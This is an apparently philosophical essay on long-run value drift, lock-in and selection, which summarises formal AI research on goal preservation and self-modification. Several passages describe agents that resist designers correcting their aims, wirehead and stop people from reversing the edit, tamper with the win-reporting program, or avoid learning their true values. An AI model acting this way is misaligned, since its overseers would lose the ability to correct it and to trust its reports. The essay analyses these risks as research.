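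Preference theorists have even more trouble calling satisfied descendants worthless. They can avoid valuing the switch by saying that it doesn't really want anything, but then they must explain what a paperclipper has that the switch lacks. They must also decide how much it matters to satisfy wants that people have deliberately made easy to satisfy. If the pianist's edited love of scales counts for as much as her old ambition, the easiest way to create an excellent future is to make everyone want what they already have. A preference theorist who dislikes this result could also count the wishes of earlier people, who may have wanted someone to still be playing sonatas.

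Pluralists can agree with most of the neutrality argument. Descendants who have lost friendship and curiosity have lost much of what pluralists value, though any pleasure they feel still has some value. The value of their future is close to zero only if the remaining goods are worthless without the lost ones, or if nobody feels anything.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel discusses that last possibility in part of his essay *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a library of rulebooks. People pass him slips written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce replies that make sense to them. He holds a conversation in Chinese without understanding it. Hoel cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which fewer than 18% thought that the room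 understands Chinese.

Hoel concludes that a system can be intelligent without being conscious, so very clever AIs might feel nothing. On integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the way a system combines information, even an exact computer simulation of a brain might be unconscious. He thinks we would owe unconscious machines no moral consideration. The survey supports his view less than it seems to, because someone can deny that the Chinese room understands Chinese and still think that other computers could feel pain. Hoel also quotes MacAskill's opposing view that the leading theories allow for digital consciousness.

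Hoel also argues, from a proof he published with Johannes Kleiner, that no experiment could falsify a theory that judges consciousness by a system's inputs and outputs alone. That is a problem for the theory as science, but it might still be true, so it remains open whether digital descendants would feel anything.

If Hoel is right about the machines, a universe containing only them would be neutral for a hedonist, however much happened in it, because nobody would be left to enjoy anything or to suffer. He calls that future a horror, which fits what we would lose but not the future itself.

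### A loop between people and their machines

Suppose AI development goes well, and people build systems that faithfully do what humanity wants and adjust as that changes. These systems give people better ways to change what they want, such as genetic engineering, brain implants and very persuasive media. People's values then shift in response to what the systems make possible, and the systems follow the new values.

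An office thermostat could behave in the same way if it followed whatever temperature the staff found comfortable, while the staff slowly got used to whatever temperature it provided. The office could become much hotter over the years without anyone complaining. Human bodies would limit the rise, because nobody gets used to working at 60°C, but people who could redesign their bodies might have no such limit.

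The first edits would be easy to defend. People already take drugs that reduce their appetite because they would rather want less food. Their grandchildren might remove genes that make some people callous, or alter soldiers so that they find it harder to see the enemy as less than human. Most of us might vote for both changes. But the gentler people who resulted would choose the next edits by their own values rather than ours.

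Each generation may approve of the next one's values even if the first would reject the values of the last. A woman may be proud of her daughter's values, and the daughter of her own daughter's, while the grandmother is horrified by her granddaughter's. After thousands of such steps, descendants might care about nothing we would recognise as worthwhile, even if no generation regretted its choices. One proponent of this argument puts the chance of that outcome at roughly 50%, but this is a personal estimate, not the result of a model.

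The changes might also have a direction. Hoel worries that parents who can design their children will choose intelligence over empathy and athleticism over bravery. Each family would gain by giving its own child an advantage, but would have little reason to pay for traits that mainly benefit other people. He expects these children to grow up brilliant, beautiful and contemptuous of everyone else. Such drift towards cruelty would be a reason to fear a bad future rather than a neutral one. The neutrality argument works best if the changes have no particular direction, like changes in fashion.

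#### Would rational people let this happen?

One objection is that learning facts should never change a rational agent's ultimate aims, only her view of how to reach them. She would also refuse a pill that made her stop caring about other people, because by her present standards the result would be terrible. If future people reason like this, they will protect their aims while changing everything else. There are formal proofs about when an agent would protect its aims in this way.

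Humans often don't reason like this. They seldom keep a clear list of ultimate aims, and many of their aims are about changing themselves. A religious man may want to become someone who loves God more than comfort. Someone taking a drug to suppress their appetite might, before starting it, have called good food one of life's great pleasures. If people can't tell which of their wants are ultimate, a policy of never changing the ultimate ones won't give them much guidance.

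Another objection is that an AI good enough to redesign human nature should also notice that the redesign is heading towards something worthless, and warn people.

Defenders of the argument reply that nobody can predict values that far ahead. A civilisation's future depends on future discoveries, including those the AI will make, and small differences now could lead to very different cultures later. But an adviser can warn that values will drift without knowing where they will end up.

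The harder problem is that people might not act on the warning. They would have to give up an attractive change today to prevent a loss thousands of years later, even though any single change contributes almost nothing to that loss. The adviser could refuse to help, but then it would be overruling the people whose wishes it exists to follow. If people told it in advance to refuse, they would be imposing their own values on everyone who came later, a form of value lock-in.

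A change counts as endorsed only if people approve of it beforehand *with full information*. If that information includes where the whole series of edits leads, the first generation might not endorse even the first edit, however sensible it looks by itself. The drift would then consist of endorsed changes only in the weaker sense that people approved of each step when they took it.

### How small changes add up

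A simple model can show how far such drift might go. It represents each generation's values as a list of weights, one for every thing the generation might care about. The correlation between two lists measures how much the generations' values overlap. An overlap of 1 means that they care about the same things in the same proportions, 0 means that their values are unrelated, and −1 means that each wants exactly what the other wants to avoid. Nobody has measured how quickly a whole civilisation's values change in these terms, so the numbers in the model are invented.

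Suppose the values of each generation have a correlation of 0.999 with those of the generation before. Suppose also that the changes are random, so that a later change is no more likely to reverse an earlier one than to add to it. The expected overlap with our values after *t* generations is then:

overlap = 0.999<sup>t</sup>

This comes to 0.37 after 1,000 generations and 0.007 after 5,000. At 25 years each, 5,000 generations would take 125,000 years, a small part of a future that could last for millions of years. Digital people who edited themselves once a month would make 5,000 edits in just over 400 years.

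More cautious edits only delay the result. If the correlation between generations were 0.9999, the overlap would take ten times as long to fall to the same level.

Random drift is also unlikely to produce the opposite of our values. If the list had a million independent entries, two lists chosen at random would typically overlap by about 0.001, positive or negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise expect random preferences to be orthogonal to ours and rarely hostile.

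The result is different if something keeps pulling values back towards a fixed component. Call the share of our present values that belongs to this component *c*. Drift then wears away only the rest:

overlap = *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.999<sup>t</sup>

| Generations | Expected overlap with no pull | Expected overlap with *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.305 |
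| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.300 |

Without a pull, the overlap falls towards zero, but with one it levels off at 0.3, however long the civilisation lasts. Even a weak pull makes a permanent difference if nobody can remove it, so the neutrality argument depends on its third premise, that nothing reliably keeps values close to ours.

Human biology currently pulls values back toward what they were, because children are born with much the same appetites and attachments as their great-grandparents, whatever the adults around them believe. This pull would disappear if people edited the genes responsible, unless they agreed to leave some of them alone. Moral facts could have a similar effect if reflective people kept rediscovering them. People could also design institutions to bring back old values, as religious revivals try to, but this would only work for values that somebody still missed.

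A pull towards something we don't value would not help. For example, if competition drew every generation towards reproducing as fast as possible, *c* might be close to zero. Lock-in would stop the drift wherever it had got to. Values frozen after 100 generations would have an expected overlap of 0.90 with ours, while values frozen after 5,000 would have almost none.

### When a small overlap is worth little

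If a future's value were proportional to the overlap between its values and ours, a future with an overlap of 0.3 would contain 30% of the value of one that shared our values completely, and the neutrality argument would fail.

The idea that value is fragile gives a reason to doubt this proportionality. It holds that losing one of our values can spoil a whole future, much as losing one part of a good life can spoil the rest. Descendants who shared all our values except our dislike of repetition might work out the most enjoyable possible afternoon and then relive it until the stars burned out. Others might keep the warm feeling of friendship but lose the wish for an actual friend, and could then simply manufacture the feeling. Still others might stop being conscious but go on making great discoveries that nobody would be there to find interesting.

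The damage from drift depends on how the ingredients of a good future combine. Suppose there are ten equally important ingredients, and drift halves the amount of each. If their contributions add, half the value remains. If they multiply, about a thousandth remains (0.5<sup>10</sup>). Losing one ingredient completely would remove a tenth of the value in the first case and all of it in the second.

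The argument from intention helps to explain why a missing value could matter so much. Agents produce far more of what they aim at than of anything else. If descendants stop aiming at friendship, they will use their resources for other things, and friendship will survive only where it happens to be useful.

The first two examples will not persuade a hedonist. If the repeated afternoon is blissful each time, she sees no reason to think the millionth is worth less than the first. Fragility also matters less if many different groups share power, since each may have lost a different part of human value. One might still care about friendship and another about novelty, and together they could preserve a good deal of what humans value.

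The argument also requires value to be implausibly fragile. The values of two people alive today surely overlap by less than 0.999. One may care about music and God, and her neighbour about football and his grandchildren. If such differences destroyed nearly all value, she should think that a future shaped by him would be almost as worthless as one shaped by paperclippers, which hardly anybody believes about their neighbours.

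Someone who thinks value is fragile could answer that the neighbours share the few parts that matter, such as caring about conscious beings. But then drift might not change those parts for a long time, especially if people know which they are and avoid editing them. Fragility makes the neutrality argument much stronger if drift affects every part of our values, but adds little if the important parts are few and well protected.

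### Drift or improvement?

So far, we have measured what survives by its overlap with present values. This would have been a poor measure in the past. A Roman who enjoyed watching gladiators kill each other might have been sorry to learn how little his descendants would care for it, but most of us think the change was an improvement. Future people may think the same about whichever of our values they have dropped.

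We can partly distinguish good changes from bad ones by how they happen, and one approach is to consider how far a person directs the change herself. A woman who finds opera dull may go every month for a year because she suspects she is missing something, and come to love it. A teenager may come to care more about his follower count than his friends because an app keeps showing it to him. Both have new values, but only the woman set out to acquire hers. On this approach, a technology can wrong people by changing their values without their direction, or by preventing them from developing new ones, as an AI would have done if it had held the woman to her original tastes.

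This distinction doesn't remove the problem of drift. Every person in a long series of generations might choose freely and carefully, without wronging anyone, and their descendants could still end up with worthless aims. Self-directed change helps more if people make it in response to good reasons. Their changes would then tend towards better values, and the model's assumption of random change would be false.

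A more radical objection is that our present values have no special authority. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett writes that favouring "human values" over "AI values" seems largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. He respects the autonomy of many humans whose values he strongly dislikes. He would also be happy to give unaligned AIs some control over the future, just as he would human children who don't share his exact values.

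Barnett expects these AIs to think much as we do in many relevant ways, so he is partly denying that values will drift as far as the neutrality argument claims. His point about autonomy also leaves open whether the outcome is good, since you can defend someone's right to collect bottle tops without thinking that each new one makes the world better.

Another reason to doubt our values is that evolution shaped them. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments of this kind. For example, people who loved their children probably left more surviving descendants than people who didn't. This would explain why we think parental love is good, whether or not it is. If our values are accidents of this sort, we may have less reason to regret losing them.

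But this objection undermines every judgment about the future's value. We need some standard of worth to say that our descendants' aims are worthless or that they are just as good as ours. Someone who gives up human standards without replacing them can't use the neutrality argument, but can't conclude that the future will be good either. The objection is more helpful in a moderate form, as a reason to be less confident that whatever differs from our values is worth nothing.

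### What nobody can judge

Some philosophers and scientists would decline to judge whether such a future has value. Hoel argues that our ethics will apply less and less as civilisations move away from ordinary human life, until we can no longer use it to judge them. He asks what it would mean to murder one individual within a planet-wide mind, or a digital person who could copy herself endlessly. He compares applying our ethics to such beings with applying it to lions.

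A future we can't judge is different from a future worth zero, though neither gives us a reason to celebrate. Zero is a definite value that we can compare with others. Adding one happy person to a future worth exactly zero would make it slightly good, and adding one mild headache instead would make it slightly bad.

Now take a planetary mind whose existence we can't compare with an empty universe. Adding one happy person to its world improves that world a little, but surely doesn't make it clearly better than an empty universe. Both before and after the addition, the world is not better, worse or equally good. If it had been exactly as good as an empty universe to begin with, the small improvement would have made it better.

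We might also be unable to judge because we don't know enough. The planetary mind might be ecstatic or in agony, and we can't tell which. There would then be a right answer, and better theories of consciousness might bring us closer to it. In the meantime, we could assign probabilities to the possible answers and calculate an expected value, which might be large and positive or large and negative. But if our concepts of good and bad don't apply to the planetary mind, there is no unknown value to assign probabilities to.

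Hoel calls several inhuman futures horrors, including one in which billions of people merge into a single mind. He also proposes a "Shakespeare Test" of whether a future civilisation could still appreciate Shakespeare's plays and whether the plays still reflect something of its life. He can make these judgements because he thinks being human is valuable in itself, apart from happiness. On that view, we could know that losing human life was terrible without knowing how to value whatever replaced it.

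The difference affects what we should do about extinction. Someone who values an inhuman future at zero can still compare it with the baseline, but someone who thinks nobody can judge its value has no number to put into the survival formula, and so can't use it to decide which to prefer.

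## Formal work on whether agents would keep their own values

The neutrality argument depends on descendants letting their aims change, either because they choose each edit or because they fail to see where the edits lead. AI researchers have studied a simpler case, in which a single agent with clear aims can rewrite them. Their work is mostly about artificial agents, whose aims are easier to describe mathematically than a person's, but much of the reasoning applies to any descendant that plans ahead and can edit its own mind.

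### Why an agent would normally refuse

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies, including a tendency to protect their own aims, unless their designers work against them. An agent deciding whether to change its aims can judge the change only by its current aims, and a future self that wants something else will usually do worse by them.

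Omohundro, in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of an agent that loves books. An arsonist offers to make it love burning them instead. The changed agent might enjoy itself enormously, but the present agent wants books to survive and can see that the enjoyment would come from burning them. So it refuses, and guards against anyone making the change without its knowledge.

The argument assumes that the agent has definite aims to protect, and Omohundro gives a reason to expect this too. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles. An agent that can inspect its own design has an incentive to remove such inconsistencies before anybody exploits them. Eventually it would behave as if it had a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how desirable it is.

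Omohundro allows a few exceptions. An agent might have an unusual aim that refers to its own aims, or it might be so short of memory that it deletes the parts of its aims it never expects to use. A more realistic exception involves threats. A shopkeeper might be robbed because thieves know he is too sensible to chase them. If he could become someone who would spend all his money on revenge, and prove it, they would leave him alone. But the change works only if it is real, so he might still be vengeful long after the thieves had gone.

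Agents may also give up their aims under pressure. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a very poor agent that accepts money to care about promoting a company's products, and a defeated agent that accepts new aims because its conquerors would otherwise destroy it. Both act rationally, since refusing would leave their old aims less fulfilled. In a future with large differences in power, values could therefore change a great deal without anyone making a mistake.

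*AI prediction case study 5* points out that Omohundro counts people who want to improve themselves as evidence for his theory, but doesn't count people who don't want to as evidence against it. Descendants who begin as people may behave as he predicts only if greater intelligence changes their motives, and the case study finds no real evidence for this in his paper. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines moral realism and the messiness of human motivation as possible weaknesses of the theory. If some moral facts motivate whoever discovers them, an intelligent enough agent might change its aims after learning them, whatever it wanted before.

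Sometimes an agent can't keep its aims unchanged even if it wants to. A medieval merchant might leave money for monks to pray his soul out of purgatory. If the monks later stop believing in purgatory, they can either spend the money on prayers they think achieve nothing or decide what he would have wanted had he known. Descendants who learn much more about the universe may often have to reinterpret old aims in this way, and they could reach different answers from one another.

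### Three ways to value a future self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates its future.

At each step, their agent does something and observes the result, and its utility function gives the step a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these scores after multiplying each one by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a score of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35, and the total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10.

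With each action, the agent chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. In another version of the model, it chooses its next policy, meaning its complete rule for acting. It can choose to stay the same. Everitt and colleagues exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make almost any change at any time, because an agent that is safe with this ability should also be safe with less of it.

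They then compare three agents:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent also scores the future with its present utility function, but correctly predicts how its changed self will act.

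Suppose an agent that collects books expects to score 0.6 in each of the next ten years, with no discounting. Someone offers it an edit that would make it perfectly satisfied with whatever happens. After the edit, it would never collect another book.

| Agent | Keep present aims | Take the edit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Takes the edit |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Doesn't mind either way |
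| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent expects to get the maximum score for ten years. The ignorant agent thinks it will go on collecting books after the edit, so it is indifferent, and it would accept the edit if it came with a free book worth 0.1. The realistic agent predicts that it would collect no books after the edit.

If the arsonist's edit would leave the hedonistic agent with only enough books to burn to score 0.3 a year, the agent refuses, because its total would be 3 instead of 6. It has no objection to burning books, but the edit would make it too hard to satisfy. A hedonistic agent's values therefore drift towards whatever is easiest to satisfy rather than at random, as with the pianist who edits herself until a single note is enough.

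Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, adopting a utility function that gives everything the top score is at least as good as any other plan. An ignorant agent is indifferent between plans that differ only in how it modifies itself, so it may damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer. But if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal according to its *original* utility function.

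The proof for realistic agents starts with an agent that has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, this successor has a lower expected value than the agent's present self, so an optimal agent won't choose it. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent can still change itself in harmless ways, for example by running faster. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Everitt and colleagues show the stronger result that no optimal policy leads to a harmful change.

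The theorem assumes that the agent is a perfect optimiser and knows what each edit will do to it. It also assumes that the agent's utility function doesn't reward or punish editing as such, that edits don't directly affect what the agent observes, and that nobody else can change its aims. The model also leaves out the merchant's problem, because the utility function scores sequences of actions and observations rather than things like souls or books, whose meaning might need translating.

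Everitt and colleagues describe the good performance of realistic agents as nearly tautological, since such agents judge everything by their original aims. The theorem is most useful for showing that goal preservation requires an agent to foresee what an edit will do and judge the result by its present aims. Designers could easily build agents that don't do both. Everitt and colleagues imagine an AI that plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. A hedonistic version would give itself the top score forever and then only need to stop people from changing it back. A realistic version would leave its utility function alone, because otherwise its future self would have no reason to win. But it might still tamper with the program that reports who won, because the theorem covers changes to an agent's aims, not to its evidence.

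Some agents that satisfy themselves in this way could do harm. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes reward-seeking agents that come to resemble agents whose only purpose is to survive. Everitt and colleagues think a hedonistic agent could become like this, because it must survive to keep enjoying its perfect score. Other versions might not care whether anyone switched them off. A civilisation of survival agents could take over many resources and use them only to protect itself.

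People seem to evaluate their futures in all three ways. A man who refuses a drug that would make him content in a prison cell is judging by his present aims. Someone who takes a dull job because he expects to stop minding is partly counting the satisfaction of a future self with lower standards. If he takes the job without considering how twenty years of it will change him, he is behaving like the ignorant agent. The neutrality argument is most plausible if descendants think in either of the last two ways when they edit their minds.

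### Agents that are still learning what to value

Preserving an agent's values is only desirable if those values are good. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent with a badly written utility function would resist its designers' attempts to correct it. An agent designed to learn its values gradually might edit itself to stop learning. Future people who want to work out what is good before they settle the galaxy would face the same difficulty, because they would already have values when they started.

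Armstrong (2015) illustrates this in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* with an example based on a comedy sketch. An agent is split 50–50 between the moral view that only cakes have value and the view that only deaths do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and before acting it can ask which view is right.

If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, since these have an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the cake. If it asks, it will do whatever turns out to be right. Half the time that gives it 1, and half the time 3, for an average of 2, so it should ask.

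But the agent prefers not to ask if it judges its future actions by its present, undecided values. If it hears that cakes are right and bakes one, it values that outcome at only 0.5. If it hears that deaths are right and causes three, it values that outcome at 1.5. The average is 1, which is less than the 1.5 it expects from causing three deaths without asking. Judging the future by present values protected the realistic agent's aims, but it leads an agent that is supposed to be learning its values to avoid learning them.

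Armstrong can correct this mistake by having the agent judge its future actions by its future values, but the agent may still deliberately avoid learning which values are right. Suppose it can already tell that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided, cause three deaths and score 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. If cakes were the easier option, it would scheme to get someone to tell it that cakes are right.

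His solution is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics". An agent that can predict which way its moral views will move should move them now. In symbols, for every possible utility function *u* and every action *a*:

expected future P(*u* is correct), if the agent does *a* = present P(*u* is correct)

The agent can still learn, because an answer may move its view from 50% to 0% or 100%. But it can't expect asking to move its view in one particular direction. By this rule, a woman who is certain that a day in a slaughterhouse would convince her that eating meat is wrong should already be convinced.

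Even this rule isn't strict enough. An agent might not know whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce, but know that it will be told "the harder one is right". Its expected view of cakes and deaths stays at 50–50, but it still wants to avoid the answer, because it would then produce one of the harder thing instead of three of the easier one. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact the agent might learn. He doesn't know how to build an agent that meets this condition, and suspects it may be too strict to be useful.

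He also proposes a cruder method, which is to compensate the agent for changing its values. When it switches from utility function *u* to utility function *v*, its total score becomes:

*v* − (expected value of *v* after the switch) + (expected value of *u* without the switch)

Suppose the agent expected to score 10 on its old aims, *u*, and expects to score 4 on its new ones, *v*. After the switch its expected total is 4 − 4 + 10 = 10, so it has no reason to resist the change or to bring it about. It fully pursues *u* until the switch and *v* afterwards. One drawback is that before the switch it gives no weight to what it will value later. For example, a young atheist built this way who knew he would be a monk by next year would still sell the monastery's library today for a trivial sum.

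People who prefer their current lives may avoid finding out what is right, and Armstrong's examples show that this can be a calculated choice. For instance, a civilisation that profits from owning digital minds might not want to find out whether those minds suffer.

### Small mistakes over a long time

Everitt's theorem assumes a perfect optimiser, which no real agent is. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but gives the agent small flaws. The agent might choose actions slightly worse than the best available, or it might optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong aims, slightly wrong beliefs, or too little patience. The paper then calculates the most future value such an agent could lose after modifying itself for a given number of steps.

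The table uses their formulas with a discount factor of 0.99, so the largest possible total is 100. The size of the error is 0.01 in each of the first three rows.

| Flaw | Does the possible loss grow over time? | Upper limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse choices than the best | Yes, exponentially | 0.01 at first, 1.5 after 500 steps, 100 after about 920 |
| Slightly wrong aims | No | 2 |
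| Slightly wrong beliefs | No | 99.5 |
| Too much discounting | No | Depends on how far the discount factor is from the correct one |

Discounting makes imperfect choice so dangerous. With γ = 0.99, everything from about the 920th step onwards is worth only 0.01 to the agent today. An agent whose decisions can be wrong by 0.01 might therefore adopt a successor that behaves well for 920 steps and achieves nothing of value afterwards. The mistake is tiny when discounted to today, but anyone who still shares the original aims at step 920 will lose all the value that remained.

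Agents with the other three flaws choose their successors as carefully as they choose everything else. If their aims are a little wrong, they pass on exactly those aims, and the error stays the same size. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the agent's beliefs at every step could still be disastrous from the start, though the true worst case might be about half the limit shown.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody outside it can correct it. How fast it deteriorates also depends heavily on its patience. With the same error of 0.01, everything could be lost after about 66 steps if γ is 0.9, but only after about 138,000 if γ is 0.9999. Descendants who gave the distant future almost as much weight as the present would be much less likely to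 lose it by accident.

Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, quotes a related warning from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose an AI modifies itself a billion times in a row without proving that each change is correct. Yudkowsky says it is guaranteed to go wrong, because it takes a fresh risk each time. If each change has a probability *p* of ruining the agent's aims, and the risks are independent, then after *n* changes:

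chance that the aims survive = (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If an agent makes a billion changes to itself, each with a one-in-a-billion risk of losing its aims, the aims have about a 37% chance of surviving. If the risk is one in a million per change, they have practically no chance. To be 99% sure of keeping them, the agent would have to reduce the risk to about one in a hundred billion per change.

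This calculation treats the aims as either intact or lost, whereas in the random-walk model they fade gradually. It also assumes that every change carries the same risk, but an agent that is improving itself might get better at checking its work. If the first change had a 1% risk and every later change had half the risk of the one before, the aims would have about a 98% chance of surviving any number of changes. The risks might not be independent either. If there is a 10% chance that the checking method has a fatal flaw, and otherwise it never fails, the aims have at least a 90% chance of surviving, however many changes the agent makes.

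A proof that covered all changes would have a similar advantage, but Tomasik doubts that anyone will find one easily. AI systems currently learn their behaviour in ways that people can't readily interpret, let alone prove things about. Another problem is that a less intelligent system has to approve a more intelligent successor, like a chess beginner who can check that a grandmaster's moves are legal but not whether they are good.

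### Fixing the aims of a whole society

A society's aims are harder to preserve than an individual's because they may not exist in any one place. Tomasik thinks future AI could resemble an economy or an ecosystem, in which many agents pursue their own aims and no single utility function describes the whole. If 60 people in a town want a park and 40 want a car park, the town will build the park by majority vote. If 21 of the park's supporters move away, it will build the car park, though nobody has changed their mind. A civilisation could likewise change direction even if every agent in it kept its own aims.

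Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose argument Tomasik discusses, has suggested that machines could make the distribution of values more stable. At present, rich people have to pay workers and leave their money to children, who may not share their values. Machines might adopt their owners' values much more faithfully. Someone with 1% of the world's resources could then keep about 1% as the economy grew, and everyone else could keep their share too. Christiano doesn't think this is very likely.

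Tomasik replies that people invest in different things, and some of those investments fail. Revolutions and wars also redistribute property, and coalitions may form to take it from whoever has the most. Christiano agrees that each owner's share would be constant only on average. A constant average isn't enough to preserve a mixture of values. If two groups each own half the world and bet everything on a coin flip, each group's expected share remains one half, but one group's values will disappear.

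Tomasik also expects values to drift faster once minds are digital and easy to edit, but easy editing would help a government that wanted to stop the drift. It could give every digital mind the same utility function and run programs that constantly searched for signs of rebellion. Totalitarian states have tried something similar with humans, with only temporary success.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* is much more confident that it will become possible to lock in values. It argues that AGI would make it technologically feasible to perfectly preserve detailed specifications of many different values far into the future. It also argues that people could build AGI-based institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

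Copying is a large part of why digital preservation differs so much from earlier attempts. Suppose an institution keeps its aims in a file that has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming corrupted each day. A single copy would almost certainly not last a billion days. If the institution instead keeps three copies, compares them every day, and replaces any copy that disagrees with the other two, it loses the aims only if at least two copies fail on the same day. If failures are independent, the chance of this on any given day is about three in a trillion. The file then has about a 99.7% chance of surviving a billion days, and more copies would raise that chance further.

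This protects the words but may not preserve their meaning. Judges can reinterpret a constitution without changing its text, and comparing the three copies of an ambiguous sentence won't reveal what its author meant. An institution could also store copies of the minds that wrote its aims, and wake one to ask when a dispute arose. As Tomasik notes, humans can't copy themselves exactly or return their brains to an earlier state, which partly explains why institutions meant to preserve old values have often failed to do so.

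The stored minds might not understand the questions, however, a problem Tomasik raises for the idea of keeping a human in charge of a future civilisation. Voters already struggle to judge which policies would give them what they want. A person from our century would understand far less about a galaxy full of fast, unfamiliar minds, and whoever explained the issues to her could strongly influence her answer. The original aims might survive perfectly in the archive but have less and less effect on what the civilisation did.

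Tomasik also argues that values might drift a great deal before a civilisation achieves goal preservation. He compares values to a golf ball that rolls around at random until it drops into a hole. The hole is goal preservation, since a civilisation that really achieves it tends to keep the values it has at that point. He then imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails getting longer and predicts that they always will. People who expect the recent growth of compassion to continue for millions of years may be making the same sort of mistake. He adds that it would be surprising if, out of all the forms of life that have existed on Earth, we were the ones whose values lasted.

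This last argument deserves some weight, but the small mammal could not have written down its values or built a machine to enforce them. If AGI makes lock-in possible soon, the people alive then will have an opportunity no earlier generation had, so earlier generations will be a poor guide to what happens next. If the technology takes thousands of years to develop, or nobody gains enough power to use it, Tomasik's expectation of almost completely alien values becomes much more plausible.

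### Testing artificial agents for drift

Today's AI agents offer a limited way to test some of these ideas. Researchers can give an agent built on a language model a goal in its written instructions, let it work for a long time among distractions, and check whether it still pursues the goal. An agent that stops pursuing it may have lost track of an instruction in a very long text. Such poor choices are relevant to the flaw that worried Tětek and colleagues, but the agent hasn't considered a change of aims and accepted it. An agent that stays on task doesn't confirm Omohundro's argument either if nobody offered it such a change. A closer test would let the agent rewrite its own instructions, or train its successor, and see what it kept. Even then, the goal would be a short task that somebody assigned to the agent, and it might not care about that task for its own sake.

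## Values shaped by competition instead of choice

A civilisation's aims could change even if every agent in it kept its own, because agents with some aims might grow faster than agents with others. Suppose every child in two religious communities keeps their parents' faith for life, but families in one community have more children. After enough generations, nearly everyone will belong to that community.

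### How a small advantage adds up

Biologists call this process selection, and it works on wealth as well as on family size. Suppose a group owns 1% of the world's resources, and its holdings grow 1% faster in each period than everyone else's. After *t* periods:

group's share = 1.01<sup>*t*</sup> / (1.01<sup>*t*</sup> + 99)

The group owns 2.7% of everything after 100 periods and 17% after 300. It passes half after about 462 periods and reaches 99% after about 924. If a period is a year, this takes less than a millennium. With an advantage of only 0.1% per period, the group would need about 4,600 periods to reach half, which is still very short compared with a future of millions of years.

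The calculation assumes that whoever inherits the group's resources also inherits its values. If 1% of the resources goes to heirs who don't share those values each period, the advantage disappears, because 1.01 × 0.99 is slightly less than 1. If only 0.5% does, the group's share rises for a long time and then levels off at 49.5%.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, separates the two effects with an equation named after the geneticist George Price:

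change in the average of *z* = Cov(*f* / average *f*, *z*) + average change in *z* from parent to offspring

Here *z* is any trait and *f* is fitness, the rate at which something reproduces. The covariance is positive when those with more of the trait reproduce faster than average. In the first period of the example, selection raises the group's share by 0.0099 percentage points, and a 1% leak lowers it by 0.0101.

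### Descendants who want descendants

In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) expects that after enough further evolution, our descendants will simply know that they want more descendants. So far, evolution has left people with a muddle of habits and desires that used to result in children. They didn't need to want descendants as such, as long as they wanted sex and felt tender towards babies. But a new environment can easily stop such desires from leading to children, as contraception shows. An agent that wants descendants as such can work out how to have them in any environment.

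He thinks this applies to biological and artificial descendants alike, and under any kind of government. If a democratic world state decided who could reproduce, selection would favour whoever was best at winning its approval. Public spirit doesn't prevent this either. A man who spends his savings on a bridge for his town helps everybody, but if he has fewer children as a result, there may be fewer people like him in later generations.

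An obvious objection is that people in rich countries have few children and customs change much faster than genes. A defender can reply that wealth and peace have temporarily weakened selection. On this view, cultures normally drift until groups with customs that favor larger families replace the rest. The Amish, who have large families and keep apart from surrounding society, are a common example.

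A grimmer version of this argument applies to morality. Foragers had norms in favour of sharing and against bullying, but clever people could gain by praising these norms in public while forming secret alliances. Farming societies that were good at war expanded, and their religions came to support their wars. Early industrial societies relaxed norms that hindered commerce. If this history is right, moral norms have repeatedly adapted to whatever kind of competition was strongest. But a group of liars would find it hard to raise an army or run a bank, and if ruthlessness were always an advantage, psychopaths should be much more common than they are.

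Hanson thinks the only way out is to stop or nearly stop evolution. This would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, and he doesn't think it is worth doing because he fears that such a civilisation would slowly rot. In a later note he accepts that there may be many stable arrangements, and that in some of them the agents who reproduce most might also achieve other things they value, but he warns that these might be hard to maintain.

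### Patience

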